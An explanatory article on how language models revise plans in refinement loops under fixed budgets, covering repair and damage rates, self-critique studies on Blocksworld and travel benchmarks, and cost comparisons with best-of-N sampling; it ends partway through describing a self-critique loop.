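# Repeated revision of language-model plans under a fixed step budget

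## How the revision loop works and what its budget limits

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT, can write a plan in a single answer, such as a travel itinerary, a staff rota or a list of moves that solves a puzzle. In a refinement loop, the model proposes a plan, receives feedback on it and revises it, one or more times. Each round is called a step, and each complete plan the model writes is called a candidate. The feedback may come from an outside checker, a separate program or environment that tests the plan and reports errors or a score. In self-critique, the model comments on its own plan without outside help. Whoever runs it sets a budget, a fixed limit on how long the loop may run.

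Two methods gave the loop its familiar form in 2023. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, one model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, with no further training. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, a model describes in words what went wrong in one attempt and keeps those notes for the next. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) object in *Thinking Costs Tokens* that neither method accounts for how many tokens the cycles use in total.

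### The loop written out

```
given: a task, a source of feedback, T steps, K candidates per step

best   = none
prompt = the task

repeat for step 1 to T:
    write K candidates in answer to the prompt
    give each candidate a score and feedback
    best = highest-scoring candidate found so far
    if best passes every test: stop
    prompt = the task + best + the feedback on best

return best
```

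Published versions of the loop differ in nearly every detail. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes Mind Evolution, a Google DeepMind system that keeps a population of plans and can show the model up to five earlier ones at once. For each rewrite, the model first acts as a critic, interpreting the checker's report, and then as an author, writing the new plan. The system stops when it finds a valid plan or after ten rounds.

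Suppose a traveller uses the basic version to plan an eight-day trip with four days in Paris, three in Vienna and three in Lisbon. The stays add up to ten days because a day of flying counts for both cities. The only direct flights are between Paris and Vienna and between Paris and Lisbon. The traveller has a ticket for a concert in Vienna on day 2. Let K be 1 and T be 3, and let the score be minus the number of broken constraints, so that a perfect plan scores 0.

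At step 1 the model proposes Paris (days 1–4), Vienna (4–6) and Lisbon (6–8). Each stay is the right length, but there is no flight from Vienna to Lisbon, and the traveller is in Paris on day 2 and misses the concert in Vienna. The plan scores −2. The next prompt contains the task, this plan and the two error messages. At step 2 the model moves Paris to the middle, giving Lisbon (1–3), Paris (3–6) and Vienna (6–8). The flights now work but the traveller still misses the concert, so this plan scores −1, the best so far. At step 3 the model reverses the order to Vienna (1–3), Paris (3–6) and Lisbon (6–8). This plan scores 0 and the loop stops.

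Revision can also make a plan worse. Suppose the third plan had been Vienna (1–3), Lisbon (3–6), Paris (6–8). The traveller would hear the concert but then need a flight that does not exist, and would spend one day too many in Lisbon and one too few in Paris, for a score of −3. A loop that returns its last plan would return this one, even though the plan from step 2 scored higher. Mind Evolution returns the best-scoring candidate instead, which requires a reliable score. A loop that runs on comments alone has no score, so the simplest thing for it to return is its last plan.

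### Kinds of planning task

The plan from step 2 scores better than the plan from step 1, but neither is much use to someone going to a concert. A valid plan meets every requirement, whereas a plan can score better just by breaking fewer requirements or, if it is already valid, by being shorter or cheaper. How much that difference matters depends on the task.

In formal puzzles, a plan's validity can be checked exactly. The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack), each with preconditions: the solver can hold only one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Researchers write such puzzles in a formal language, PDDL, that lists the actions, the starting position and the goal. A program called VAL can then confirm that every action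 in a plan is possible when its turn comes and that the plan reaches the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) note in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that the Blocksworld puzzles in PlanBench, a widely used collection, have at most 5 blocks, while their own have up to 477.

Corrêa and colleagues accept any valid plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, also measure how much longer a valid plan is than the shortest one. The optimality gap is (L − L\*) / L\*, where L is the number of actions in the plan and L\* is the number in the shortest possible plan. A ten-action plan for a puzzle whose shortest solution has eight actions has a gap of 0.25.

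A second family of benchmarks has constraints written in ordinary language. TravelPlanner consists of 1,225 trip requests. According to *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), an itinerary gets a final pass if it has the required format and breaks no hard constraints (the traveller's stated wishes, such as a budget) or commonsense constraints. Some commonsense rules do not appear in the request. Lee and colleagues give two examples: the trip must end where it began, and nobody should eat at the same restaurant twice. Feedback can therefore tell the model about rules it was never given, as well as point out its mistakes.

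TravelPlanner also comes in two forms, and their scores are not comparable. In the sole-planning form, which Lee and colleagues use, the prompt lists the available hotels, restaurants and transport. In the tool-using form, the model has to look these up first, and can fail at that step before it plans anything. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) both study the tool-using form.

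Natural Plan covers trips like the one above, meetings across a city, and calendar scheduling. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer travel benchmark with 533 solvable tasks and 267 that provably have no solution. The right response to an unsolvable task is to say that it has no solution and explain why. A loop that stops only when it finds a valid itinerary would use its entire step budget on each of those 267 tasks.

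Solutions to optimisation problems have a numerical score, but it is often unclear when the search is finished. In Natural Plan's meeting task, the aim is to meet as many people as possible, and sometimes no schedule includes them all. A checker can count the meetings in a schedule but cannot certify that no better schedule exists, so Lee and colleagues let every search on this task run to its limit. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead sets shopping tasks with exactly one best answer. The model has to fill a cart at the lowest total price, coupons included.

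Some plans, such as a research proposal or a strategy for a small charity, have no exact test, so people or another model must judge them. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) falls between exact testing and pure judgement. It covers more than 30 types of everyday planning task, with a checklist for each, and a model decides which items a plan satisfies. Model judges give inconsistent grades. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model graded the same set of plans three times, and the success rate on the meeting task moved by 12 percentage points between gradings.

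### What a budget counts

People state budgets in steps, candidates, model calls, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and by which providers bill) or money. Even the number of candidates leaves a lot open. Forty candidates can mean three quite different runs:

| Steps (T) | Candidates per step (K) | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | Writes one plan, then revises 39 times |
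| 8 | 5 | Writes five plans, then makes seven rounds of five revisions |
| 1 | 40 | Writes forty separate plans and revises nothing |

The last row is best-of-N with N equal to 40. Each candidate is a fresh draw, a plan written from the task alone, and the procedure returns the one with the highest score. Fresh draws can all run at the same time, whereas a chain of 40 has to finish each plan before starting the next. There are also mixed designs, such as the system proposed in *ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026), in which a controlling model reads the fresh draws so far and decides whether to request another, up to a maximum of T.

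Coverage is the share of tasks on which at least one candidate is correct, whether or not the procedure returns it. (Corrêa and colleagues use the word differently, for the number of tasks solved.) With an exact checker, best-of-N returns a correct plan whenever it has drawn one, so its success rate equals its coverage. If every draw has the same independent chance p of being correct, the chance that at least one of N is correct is

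1 − (1 − p)^N

which for p = 0.05 and N = 40 comes to 87%. Real tasks do not share one p. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, solved 5.6% of TravelPlanner's validation tasks in one try, and the formula would put 800 tries at practically 100%. Lee and colleagues measured 55.6%. Some tasks are close to hopeless for a given model however often it draws.

Methods with the same limit on candidates can also differ widely in cost. Lee and colleagues allowed each method up to 800 candidates per task. On TravelPlanner, best-of-N averaged 472 calls and US$0.47 per task, while their revision chains, ten separate threads of up to 80 turns, averaged 280 calls and US$2.75. The model wrote about 1,000 tokens per call in both cases, but its input was roughly 127,000 tokens per call in the chains and 9,400 in best-of-N, presumably because each turn in a chain included the conversation before it. A single answer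 from o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers), cost US$0.60, more than a best-of-N run with the cheaper model.

Counting tokens helps, provided the count reflects that input tokens cost less than output tokens. Nolasque and colleagues counted each input token as 0.17 of an output token, in line with the prices of GPT-5.4 mini, and ran that model on 1,000 questions about financial reports under 14 budgets. With 1,000 weighted tokens, a single direct answer was right on 18% of questions. A system that first planned its searches and then checked its answers got only one question right, because the planning call left too few tokens for an answer. At 1,500 tokens, the planning system did better, with 24% right against 20.6% for the direct answer. These are not planning tasks, but a refinement loop has the same kind of overhead, because prompts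 and comments use up part of the budget before any of it is spent on plans.

### How good the first answer already is

How much revision can improve results depends on how often a model's first plan works. The table shows the share of tasks for which the model produced a fully correct plan without a refinement loop. The dates are when the results were published. In the tool-using rows, the model made many look-ups before giving its one final plan.

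| Task | Model | Fully correct | Results from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal puzzles, eight kinds | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% (245 of 360) | Corrêa and colleagues, May 2026 version |
| Formal puzzles, eight kinds | GPT-5 | 57% (205 of 360) | Corrêa and colleagues, May 2026 version |
| Natural Plan, meetings | Gemini 3 Flash / GPT-5.4 | 84.4% / 85.3% | La Malfa and colleagues, May 2026 version |
| Natural Plan, trips | Gemini 3 Flash / GPT-5.4 | 98.4% / 5.3% | La Malfa and colleagues, May 2026 version |
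| Everyday planning, 30+ types | GPT-5.4, highest effort | 63.2% | Zhao and colleagues, May 2026 |
| TravelPlanner with tools | GPT-5 | 21.2% | Zhu and colleagues, September 2025 |
| TravelPlanner with tools | Kimi-K2.5 | under 15% | Wu and colleagues, March 2026 |
| DeepPlanning travel, with tools | GPT-5.2, high effort | 35.0% | Zhang and colleagues, January 2026 |
| TREK travel, with tools | GPT-5.6 | 46.2% | Qi and colleagues, July 2026 |

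On short, well-specified tasks, some models' first plans rarely need revision. Gemini 3 Flash solved between 96.8% and 99.2% of the problems in each of the four PlanBench sets that La Malfa and colleagues tried, while GPT-5.4 solved between 7.3% and 49.3%. Different settings may explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 produced fully correct travel plans in 0.4% of cases with reasoning switched off and in 35.0% at high effort, so it is hard to predict the quality of a first plan from the model's name alone.

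GPT-5.4's score of 5.3% on trips probably reflects how it counts days rather than a failure to plan. Natural Plan counts a day of flying as a day in both cities, but La Malfa and colleagues inspected plans from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini and found that these models count it only for the city of departure. A checker that reported the benchmark's convention would let a loop repair many such plans at once. The higher score could then be mistaken for evidence that revision improves planning, when the model had only learned how the benchmark counts days.

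The large puzzles are a harder test. Corrêa and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same 360 tasks, and it solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning program they ran, but it left nearly a third of the tasks unsolved. It solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks.

Long itineraries and schedules leave the most room for improvement, and many of the failures there look like near misses. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 satisfied 92% of all checklist items, but only 63% of its plans satisfied every item. On problems with 15 or more items, only 40% did. About two thirds of the faulty plans failed mainly because of a wrong calculation or assignment, and about 15% because the model left out a requirement. On TREK, GPT-5.6 met travellers' unstated needs, such as facilities for a disabled guest, on only 46.3% of the tasks that had them, but it passed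 every other kind of check at least 86.7% of the time. A plan with one wrong hotel seems a good candidate for revision, provided the feedback identifies the hotel. Most models do much worse. The median of the 15 that Qi and colleagues tested produced a fully correct itinerary on 6.6% of solvable tasks.

A valid first plan may be longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld puzzles with growing numbers of target blocks. The model solved about 58% of them, but only 21% with the fewest possible moves. When each tower held two target blocks, the share solved optimally fell to 10%, and valid plans were about 25–35% longer than the minimum. These results are weaker than the paper's claim that the plans follow the theoretical minimum almost perfectly suggests. A loop that stops at the first valid plan would leave the extra moves in place.

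## How often a revision repairs a plan and how often it damages one

The repair rate, α, is the probability that one revision corrects a wrong plan. The damage rate, β, is the probability that one revision makes a correct plan wrong. Whether another revision is worth making depends on these two rates and on what share of the plans are already correct.

### The two-rate model

Suppose a model has written plans for many tasks, a share Q of them are right, and the model now revises every plan once. A fraction 1 − β of the right plans survive, and a fraction α of the wrong plans become right. The new share of right plans is

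Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α

Subtracting Q gives the change that the revision makes:

(1 − Q)α − Qβ

Revision helps when the repairs, (1 − Q)α, exceed the losses, Qβ. This condition is equivalent to Q < α/(α + β) and to α/β > Q/(1 − Q). The last form is easier to apply mentally. For example, with nine right plans for every wrong one, the repair rate must be more than nine times the damage rate.

Take α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, and start with 100 plans of which 40 are right.

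| Step | Right before | Repaired | Damaged | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 18 | 4 | 54 |
| 2 | 54 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 62.4 |
| 3 | 62.4 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 67.4 |

The share of right plans keeps rising towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. If 90 of the 100 plans are right at the start and the two rates stay the same, the first revision repairs 3 of the 10 wrong plans and damages 9 of the 90 right ones, which leaves 84 right. Further revisions bring the share down towards 75%. Even at 75%, each revision still repairs 7.5 plans and damages 7.5 on average.

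Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend the calculation to any number of steps. In the notation used here, if Q₀ is the starting share and Q\* is α/(α + β), the share after t steps is

Q\* + (1 − α − β)^t × (Q₀ − Q\*)

In the example, 1 − α − β is 0.6, so each step removes 40% of the remaining distance to 75%, and most of the change comes early. The formula also implies that the starting share has no lasting effect. To test this, Yang and colleagues set the starting accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model, to values between 0% and 100% by choosing which answers it had to revise. After repeated revision, its accuracy settled at the same level from every starting value. Rates measured on a single revision also predicted the model's accuracy over five revisions quite closely. The tasks were questions in mathematics,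 coding and general knowledge, and the model saw only its latest answer at each step.

If β is 0, for example because an exact checker stops the loop once a plan is right, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − α)^t × (1 − Q₀). In theory, the share of right plans rises towards 100% with repeated revision. This prediction fails if the model's repair rate is close to zero on some tasks, as does the prediction from the formula for fresh draws.

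### Why a good first plan raises the bar

As first plans improve, revision has fewer errors to repair and more correct plans to damage. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that the ratio of repair rate to damage rate needed for a net gain rises steeply with initial accuracy. When 75% of answers are right, the repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate, and when 95% are right, more than 19 times. Since a repair rate cannot exceed 1, revision at 95% accuracy cannot produce a net gain if the damage rate is above 1/19, or about 5%.

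On Natural Plan's trip-planning tasks, Gemini 3 Flash starts at 98.4%. If it revised every plan with a repair rate of 30%, a damage rate above 0.5% would lower its score. GPT-5.4 starts at 5.3%, so revision with the same repair rate would raise its score even if it damaged every correct plan. The same revision prompt could therefore look excellent when tested on GPT-5.4 and harmful when tested on Gemini 3 Flash.

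### Measured rates

Most measurements of the two rates come from questions with known answers, mainly in mathematics, rather than from plans. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 11 models answer questions and then simply asked them each question again. Reitich gave one small model another model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and compared its answers with those it had given on its own. This differs slightly from revision because the model did not see its own earlier answer, but the two rates still describe the outcome.

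In the table, the rows with worked solutions come from Reitich, and the other rows come from Yang and colleagues' 2024 paper. GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The break-even share is α/(α + β). Above that share, another revision lowers accuracy.

| Model and task | Right before | α | β | Break-even share | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
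| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% | 78.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 81.3% | 33.8% | 4.4% | 88% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU | 84.3% | 49.6% | 11.6% | 81% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.2 with Mistral's worked solutions, arithmetic | 83.8% | 39.5% | 27.2% | 59% | 67.4% |
| Mistral with Llama 3.2's worked solutions, arithmetic | 34.6% | 80.4% | 5.8% | 93% | 85.2% |

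On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo had a higher ratio of repair to damage than Llama 3 8B (7.5 against 5.4), but revision lowered its accuracy and raised Llama's. Because 93.6% of its answers were already right, GPT-4 Turbo needed a ratio of 14.6 to avoid losing accuracy, whereas Llama needed only 2.4. Someone who looked only at accuracy before and after revision would probably conclude that Llama was better at revising.

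Knowing only the accuracy before and after revision can also leave the repair and damage rates almost unknown. Reitich gives the example of GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K problems, where Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that one round of self-correction lowered the number of right answers from 191 to 183. GPT-4 might have damaged 8 answers and repaired none, or damaged 17 and repaired all 9 that were wrong, so its repair rate could be anything from 0 to 1. To measure the rates, researchers have to record whether each answer was right before and after revision.

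Liu and Meng (2026) reach the same break-even condition in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, using more recent models. They had the models repeatedly revise their answers to GSM8K, harder mathematics problems and questions that need several steps of everyday reasoning. The reasoning model o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points in accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 and some others lost accuracy. A damage rate of 0.5% separated the models that lost accuracy from those that did not.

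That figure is a useful warning that a little damage can cancel the gains, but it is not a general limit. The break-even value of β depends on the repair rate and on the share of answers that are already right. If 95% of answers are right and the repair rate is 10%, the damage rate has to stay below about 0.5%. If half the answers are right, the same repair rate can make up for any damage rate below 10%. A break-even rate near zero is therefore to be expected for capable models on questions they mostly answer correctly. A model working on long itineraries may have a much higher break-even rate.

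Liu and Meng also lowered the damage rate by telling GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, to verify its answer before changing anything. The rate fell from 2% to 0%, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. (A damage rate of 2% can lower the score by at most 2 points per revision, so the original loss presumably built up over several.) This is stronger evidence than the comparison between models, because only the prompt changed. The gain was tiny because the prompt stopped the damage without producing many repairs. Liu and Meng suspect that a higher repair rate requires training.

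Changing the prompt can also raise or lower both rates together. When Yang and colleagues encouraged Llama 3 8B to be confident in its answers in the 2024 experiments, damage on GSM8K fell from 8.3% to 6.5%, but repair also fell, from 44.9% to 32.9%. The break-even share stayed at about 84%. When they told the model to look for errors, a plausible instruction for a refinement loop, repair rose only from 44.9% to 47.9%, while damage rose from 8.3% to 22.3% and the break-even share dropped to 68%.

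Extra material in the prompt can also do harm. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 short Python programs that it had written and that had passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them (7.8%). When the prompt also included a second model's attempt, it broke 100 (28.0%). Because all 357 programs were correct to begin with, the experiment did not test whether the added material would help repair wrong ones. The results show that β depends on the whole set-up, including the model, the task and everything in the prompt.

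### What two fixed rates leave out

If the rates are fixed and α + β is below 1, the share of right plans moves steadily towards its break-even level, so it can't rise and then fall. (If α + β were above 1, the share would jump back and forth across that level, but wrong plans would then have to be more likely than right ones to be right after a revision.) In some loops the share does rise and then fall, so either the rates change between steps or the tasks differ in difficulty.

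The rates of repair and damage can change because the prompt changes. In a stress test in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the share of right answers rose from 45% to 87% over two repairs, then fell to 12% after the researchers deliberately introduced a mismatched prompt at round 3. The prompt changes less drastically in ordinary loops, where it gets longer at every step if it includes all the earlier attempts.

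In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) ran a loop of that kind. Six models, the largest of them Gemini 2.0 Flash, revised answers to factual questions and to questions about ambiguous pronouns for up to five rounds. When the models wrote answers in their own words, most repairs came in the early rounds and damage grew in the later ones. Accuracy rose quickly and then often levelled off or fell. When the models picked from a list of options, they repaired few answers and damaged few.

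The shift from repairs to damage could occur even if the rates had not changed. In the worked example above, α and β were fixed, but repairs fell from 18 to 11.3 over three steps and damage rose from 4 to 6.2, because there were fewer wrong plans to repair and more right ones to damage. The falls in accuracy are better evidence that the rates changed, because fixed rates cannot produce a fall after a rise.

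When tasks differ in difficulty, the number of right plans can rise and then fall even if no task's repair or damage rate changes. In a set of 100 tasks, for example, suppose the first plan is wrong on 50, and each revision has an 80% chance of repairing it and never does damage. The first plan is right on the other 50, but each revision has a 10% chance of spoiling it permanently. The expected number of right plans goes from 50 to 85, 88.5, 86 and 83 over four revisions, because the easy repairs are soon finished while the damage continues. The repair rate across all 100 tasks falls from 80% at the first revision to 53% at the second and 14% at the third.

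*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models checking their own answers became steadily worse at recognising the right answers still in the loop. A selection effect of this sort may explain part of the decline. Answers that a model accepts leave the loop, so the right answers that remain are ones it has already rejected at least once. These may have been the hardest to recognise from the start.

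Mixed difficulty also makes it hard to apply rates from one set of tasks to another. Reitich measured rates on arithmetic problems with five nesting depths and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the mix of depths stayed the same, predictions from a single pair of rates for all problems were off by less than 1 percentage point on average. When the new problems all had the same depth, the average error was about 7 points, and using separate rates for each depth reduced it to just under 4. Values of α and β measured on three-city trips may therefore not hold for ten-city trips.

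The two-rate model also treats every plan as either right or wrong, which is a greater limitation for plans than for arithmetic answers because a long plan can contain many separate errors. The itinerary for Paris, Vienna and Lisbon broke two constraints at first, one after the first revision, and none after the second. Under the two-rate model, the first revision counts as a failure, although it fixed one of the two errors. If each revision typically removes one error, a plan with three errors has almost no chance of becoming right at the first or second revision and a good chance at the third. A better model would track the number of errors in each plan and the chance of moving from each number to every other.

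Long plans are also easier to damage. If a plan has to satisfy 15 requirements and a rewrite has a 1% chance of breaking each one independently, the damage rate is 1 − 0.99^15, or 14%. With 30 requirements, it is 26%. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation suggests that a model which rewrites a whole itinerary to change one hotel has a considerable chance of damaging the rest.

When plans have graded scores, the size of each improvement or loss matters, not just the number of errors. A revision might make a valid plan two moves shorter, one dollar cheaper, or invalid, and α and β record only the last of these changes. The two-rate model also assumes that the loop always passes on its latest plan. If the loop reliably keeps the best plan instead, a revision that damages a plan uses up only a step of the budget.

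### Whether stronger models make errors that are harder to correct

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) proposes that the repair rate falls as models improve. According to its "error depth hypothesis", weaker models make many shallow errors, such as slips in calculation, while stronger models make fewer but deeper ones, such as misreading the problem. If so, revision would be less attractive for stronger models, both because their repair rate is lower and because more of their plans are right to begin with.

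The hypothesis is based on tests of three older models on 500 of the more complex problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-Chat answered 94% correctly and repaired 5 of its 30 errors (16.7%). GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 66% correctly and repaired 45 of 168 errors (26.8%), and Claude 3 Haiku answered 70% correctly and repaired 43 of 148 (29.1%).

Thirty errors is a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5 if it had repaired three more errors.

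The evidence about types of error is also weak. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's, as the hypothesis predicts, but the models themselves assigned these labels. Claude 3 Haiku fits the hypothesis less well. It repaired slightly more of its errors than GPT-3.5 did, although only 37% of its errors were calculation slips.

Li's test of longer loops offers somewhat better support. Over up to three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 repaired 68% of its errors and Claude 61%. DeepSeek repaired only 20% and made almost no progress after the first round. If it had kept repairing 16.7% of its remaining errors each round, it would have reached about 42%, so it seems to have had some errors that it could not repair by trying again. This result rests on 30 errors from one model, so it is hard to say whether it reflects the model's strength or those particular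 problems.

The 2024 measurements by Yang and colleagues allow a broader test because they include a weaker and a stronger model from each of four families. The table gives repair rates in per cent and model sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Weaker → stronger model | GSM8K | MMLU | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B → 70B | 44.9 → 48.1 | 13.1 → 16.2 | 29.8 → 49.3 |
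| Qwen2.5, 7B → 72B | 14.5 → 7.5 | 18.0 → 13.5 | 13.8 → 41.5 |
| DeepSeek, 7B → 67B | 5.6 → 3.7 | 1.3 → 12.9 | 1.2 → 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-4 Turbo | 33.8 → 23.9 | 20.5 → 49.6 | 58.8 → 40.6 |

The stronger model was more accurate in all twelve comparisons, but its repair rate was lower in only five. Three of those five are on GSM8K, the source of Li's problems, so the lower repair rates may have more to do with school mathematics than with strong models in general. The BoolQ results deserve less weight because changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always makes it right.

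Revision can still raise accuracy when the repair rate is lower, if the damage rate is lower too. On GSM8K, the larger Qwen model repaired about half as large a share of its errors as the smaller one, but its damage rate was 0.1%, compared with 0.6% for the smaller model. Revision raised the larger model's accuracy from 95.7% to 95.9%.

Any comparison of this kind is unfair because each model revises its own errors, and a stronger model's errors come from harder questions. A fairer test would give both models the same wrong plans. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) takes a step in that direction by planting errors in answers, partly because capable models make too few of their own to study. It found that models often fail to correct an error in what appears to be their own work, yet correct the same error when it comes from someone else. Depth cannot explain this difference, since the error is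 identical.

There is little evidence from newer models. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight answers to each of 86 competition mathematics problems. At least one answer was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a right one on only 41.9%. This suggests that recent models still have trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which would tend to lower α and raise β. However, the model was choosing between answers, not revising them. Liu and Meng's results are more relevant and show no simple decline with model strength, since Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better after revision and GPT-5 did worse.

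## When the model criticises its own plan

Exact checkers such as VAL work only on tasks whose rules someone has written in a formal language. For most other plans, the easiest source of feedback to use is the model itself. Between 2023 and 2025, two groups tested self-critique on almost the same puzzles, small Blocksworld problems, and reached opposite conclusions. A group at Arizona State University found that GPT-4 was a poor judge of its own plans. A group at Google DeepMind found that Gemini 1.5 Pro could raise its success rate from 49.8% to 85.5% by criticising its own plans. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the instructions each group gave the model for checking plans.

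### GPT-4 as its own judge

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld puzzles. GPT-4 wrote a plan and was then prompted to judge it and explain any errors. Its explanation went into the prompt for the next plan. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved a plan or after 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40 puzzles with a single plan and 55 with the loop. When VAL judged the plans and GPT-4 only wrote them, the loop solved 88.

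Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the 15 extra solutions may have come simply from having more tries. They are more worried about the wrong plans that GPT-4 approved. Of the 92 final plans it approved, 38 were invalid, or about two in five.

GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 wrong final plans, which the paper reports as a false-positive rate of 84%. This overstates how often GPT-4 approved a wrong plan at any single check, because it leaves out the wrong plans that GPT-4 correctly rejected and replaced in earlier rounds. In a later test on 500 Blocksworld plans, GPT-4 approved only 18.6% of the wrong ones. Even at that rate, if GPT-4 made this mistake independently in each round, a puzzle that it could not solve would have a 95% chance of ending with an approved wrong plan within 15 rounds.

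In a later paper, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) separated three jobs that self-critique combines: deciding whether a solution is right (verification), writing a critique of it, and using the critique to write a better solution. They tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld and three other tasks. In Game of 24, the solver uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and relations.

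| Task | Right with one answer | Right after self-critique | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

If the model approves a wrong answer, the loop stops too soon, but if it rejects a right one, it has to revise a correct answer and may make it worse. On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every right answer, kept revising until it ran out of rounds and usually ended with a worse answer.

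Stechly and colleagues describe the overall result as a collapse in performance, which is fair for graph colouring. But each task had only 100 instances, and performance on Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld fell by only two and four instances respectively. Self-critique helped on ordinary Blocksworld. It also did better there than taking the most common of 15 separate answers, which was right on 42% of the puzzles, so GPT-4's verdicts must have had some value.

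GPT-4's written critiques were unreliable too. It invented links in the networks and made false statements about whether an action's preconditions held. When Stechly and colleagues showed it only expressions that equal 24, it worked out the value correctly for 81.6% of them but approved only 79.1%, so it rejected some answers that it had just calculated to be right. To test how well GPT-4 used critiques, they replaced its verdicts and comments with those of an exact checker, and its scores rose on all four tasks. On Blocksworld at least, GPT-4 had more trouble judging plans than improving them.

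Hopes for self-critique rested partly on an argument from computer science that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Stechly and colleagues doubt that this applies to language models. They argue that if a model answers mainly by retrieving patterns similar to ones it has seen, the amount of computation a task requires in theory does little to predict how well the model will do it.

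Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found the same weakness outside planning. They introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision in which the model gets no outside information about whether its answer is right. GPT-4's loss of accuracy on school mathematics, discussed above, is one of their results. Other models did much worse. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of self-correction, apparently because the wrong options were plausible enough for the model to choose them after being told to look for mistakes.

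Huang and colleagues also explain why earlier papers had reported gains. Some experiments had used the answer key to stop revision once the answer was correct, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5's score on school mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the key was used this way, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds without it.

Other experiments had started from a poor first prompt. In one writing task, the model had to include all the concepts on a list. Self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt had. When Huang and colleagues put the full description into the first prompt, a single answer scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. Natural Plan's way of counting travel days, described earlier, could cause a similar problem.

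### A loop that checks every action

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, came back to Blocksworld with models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro. (Bohnet also led the 2026 study of plan lengths described earlier.) Their loop has four parts:

1. The model receives the rules of the puzzle in PDDL, 16 solved examples and a new puzzle, and writes a plan.
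2. In a separate call, the same model goes through the plan one action at a time. It looks up the action's preconditions, decides whether they hold and writes out the state that the action produces. It finishes with one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the plan does not reach the goal.
3. If the verdict is "correct", the loop stops and returns the plan.
4. Otherwise the failed plan and its critique go into the prompt, and the model writes a new plan. This continues for up to ten rounds, after which the loop returns the last plan.

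VAL measures how many of the returned plans are valid but gives the model no feedback during the loop.

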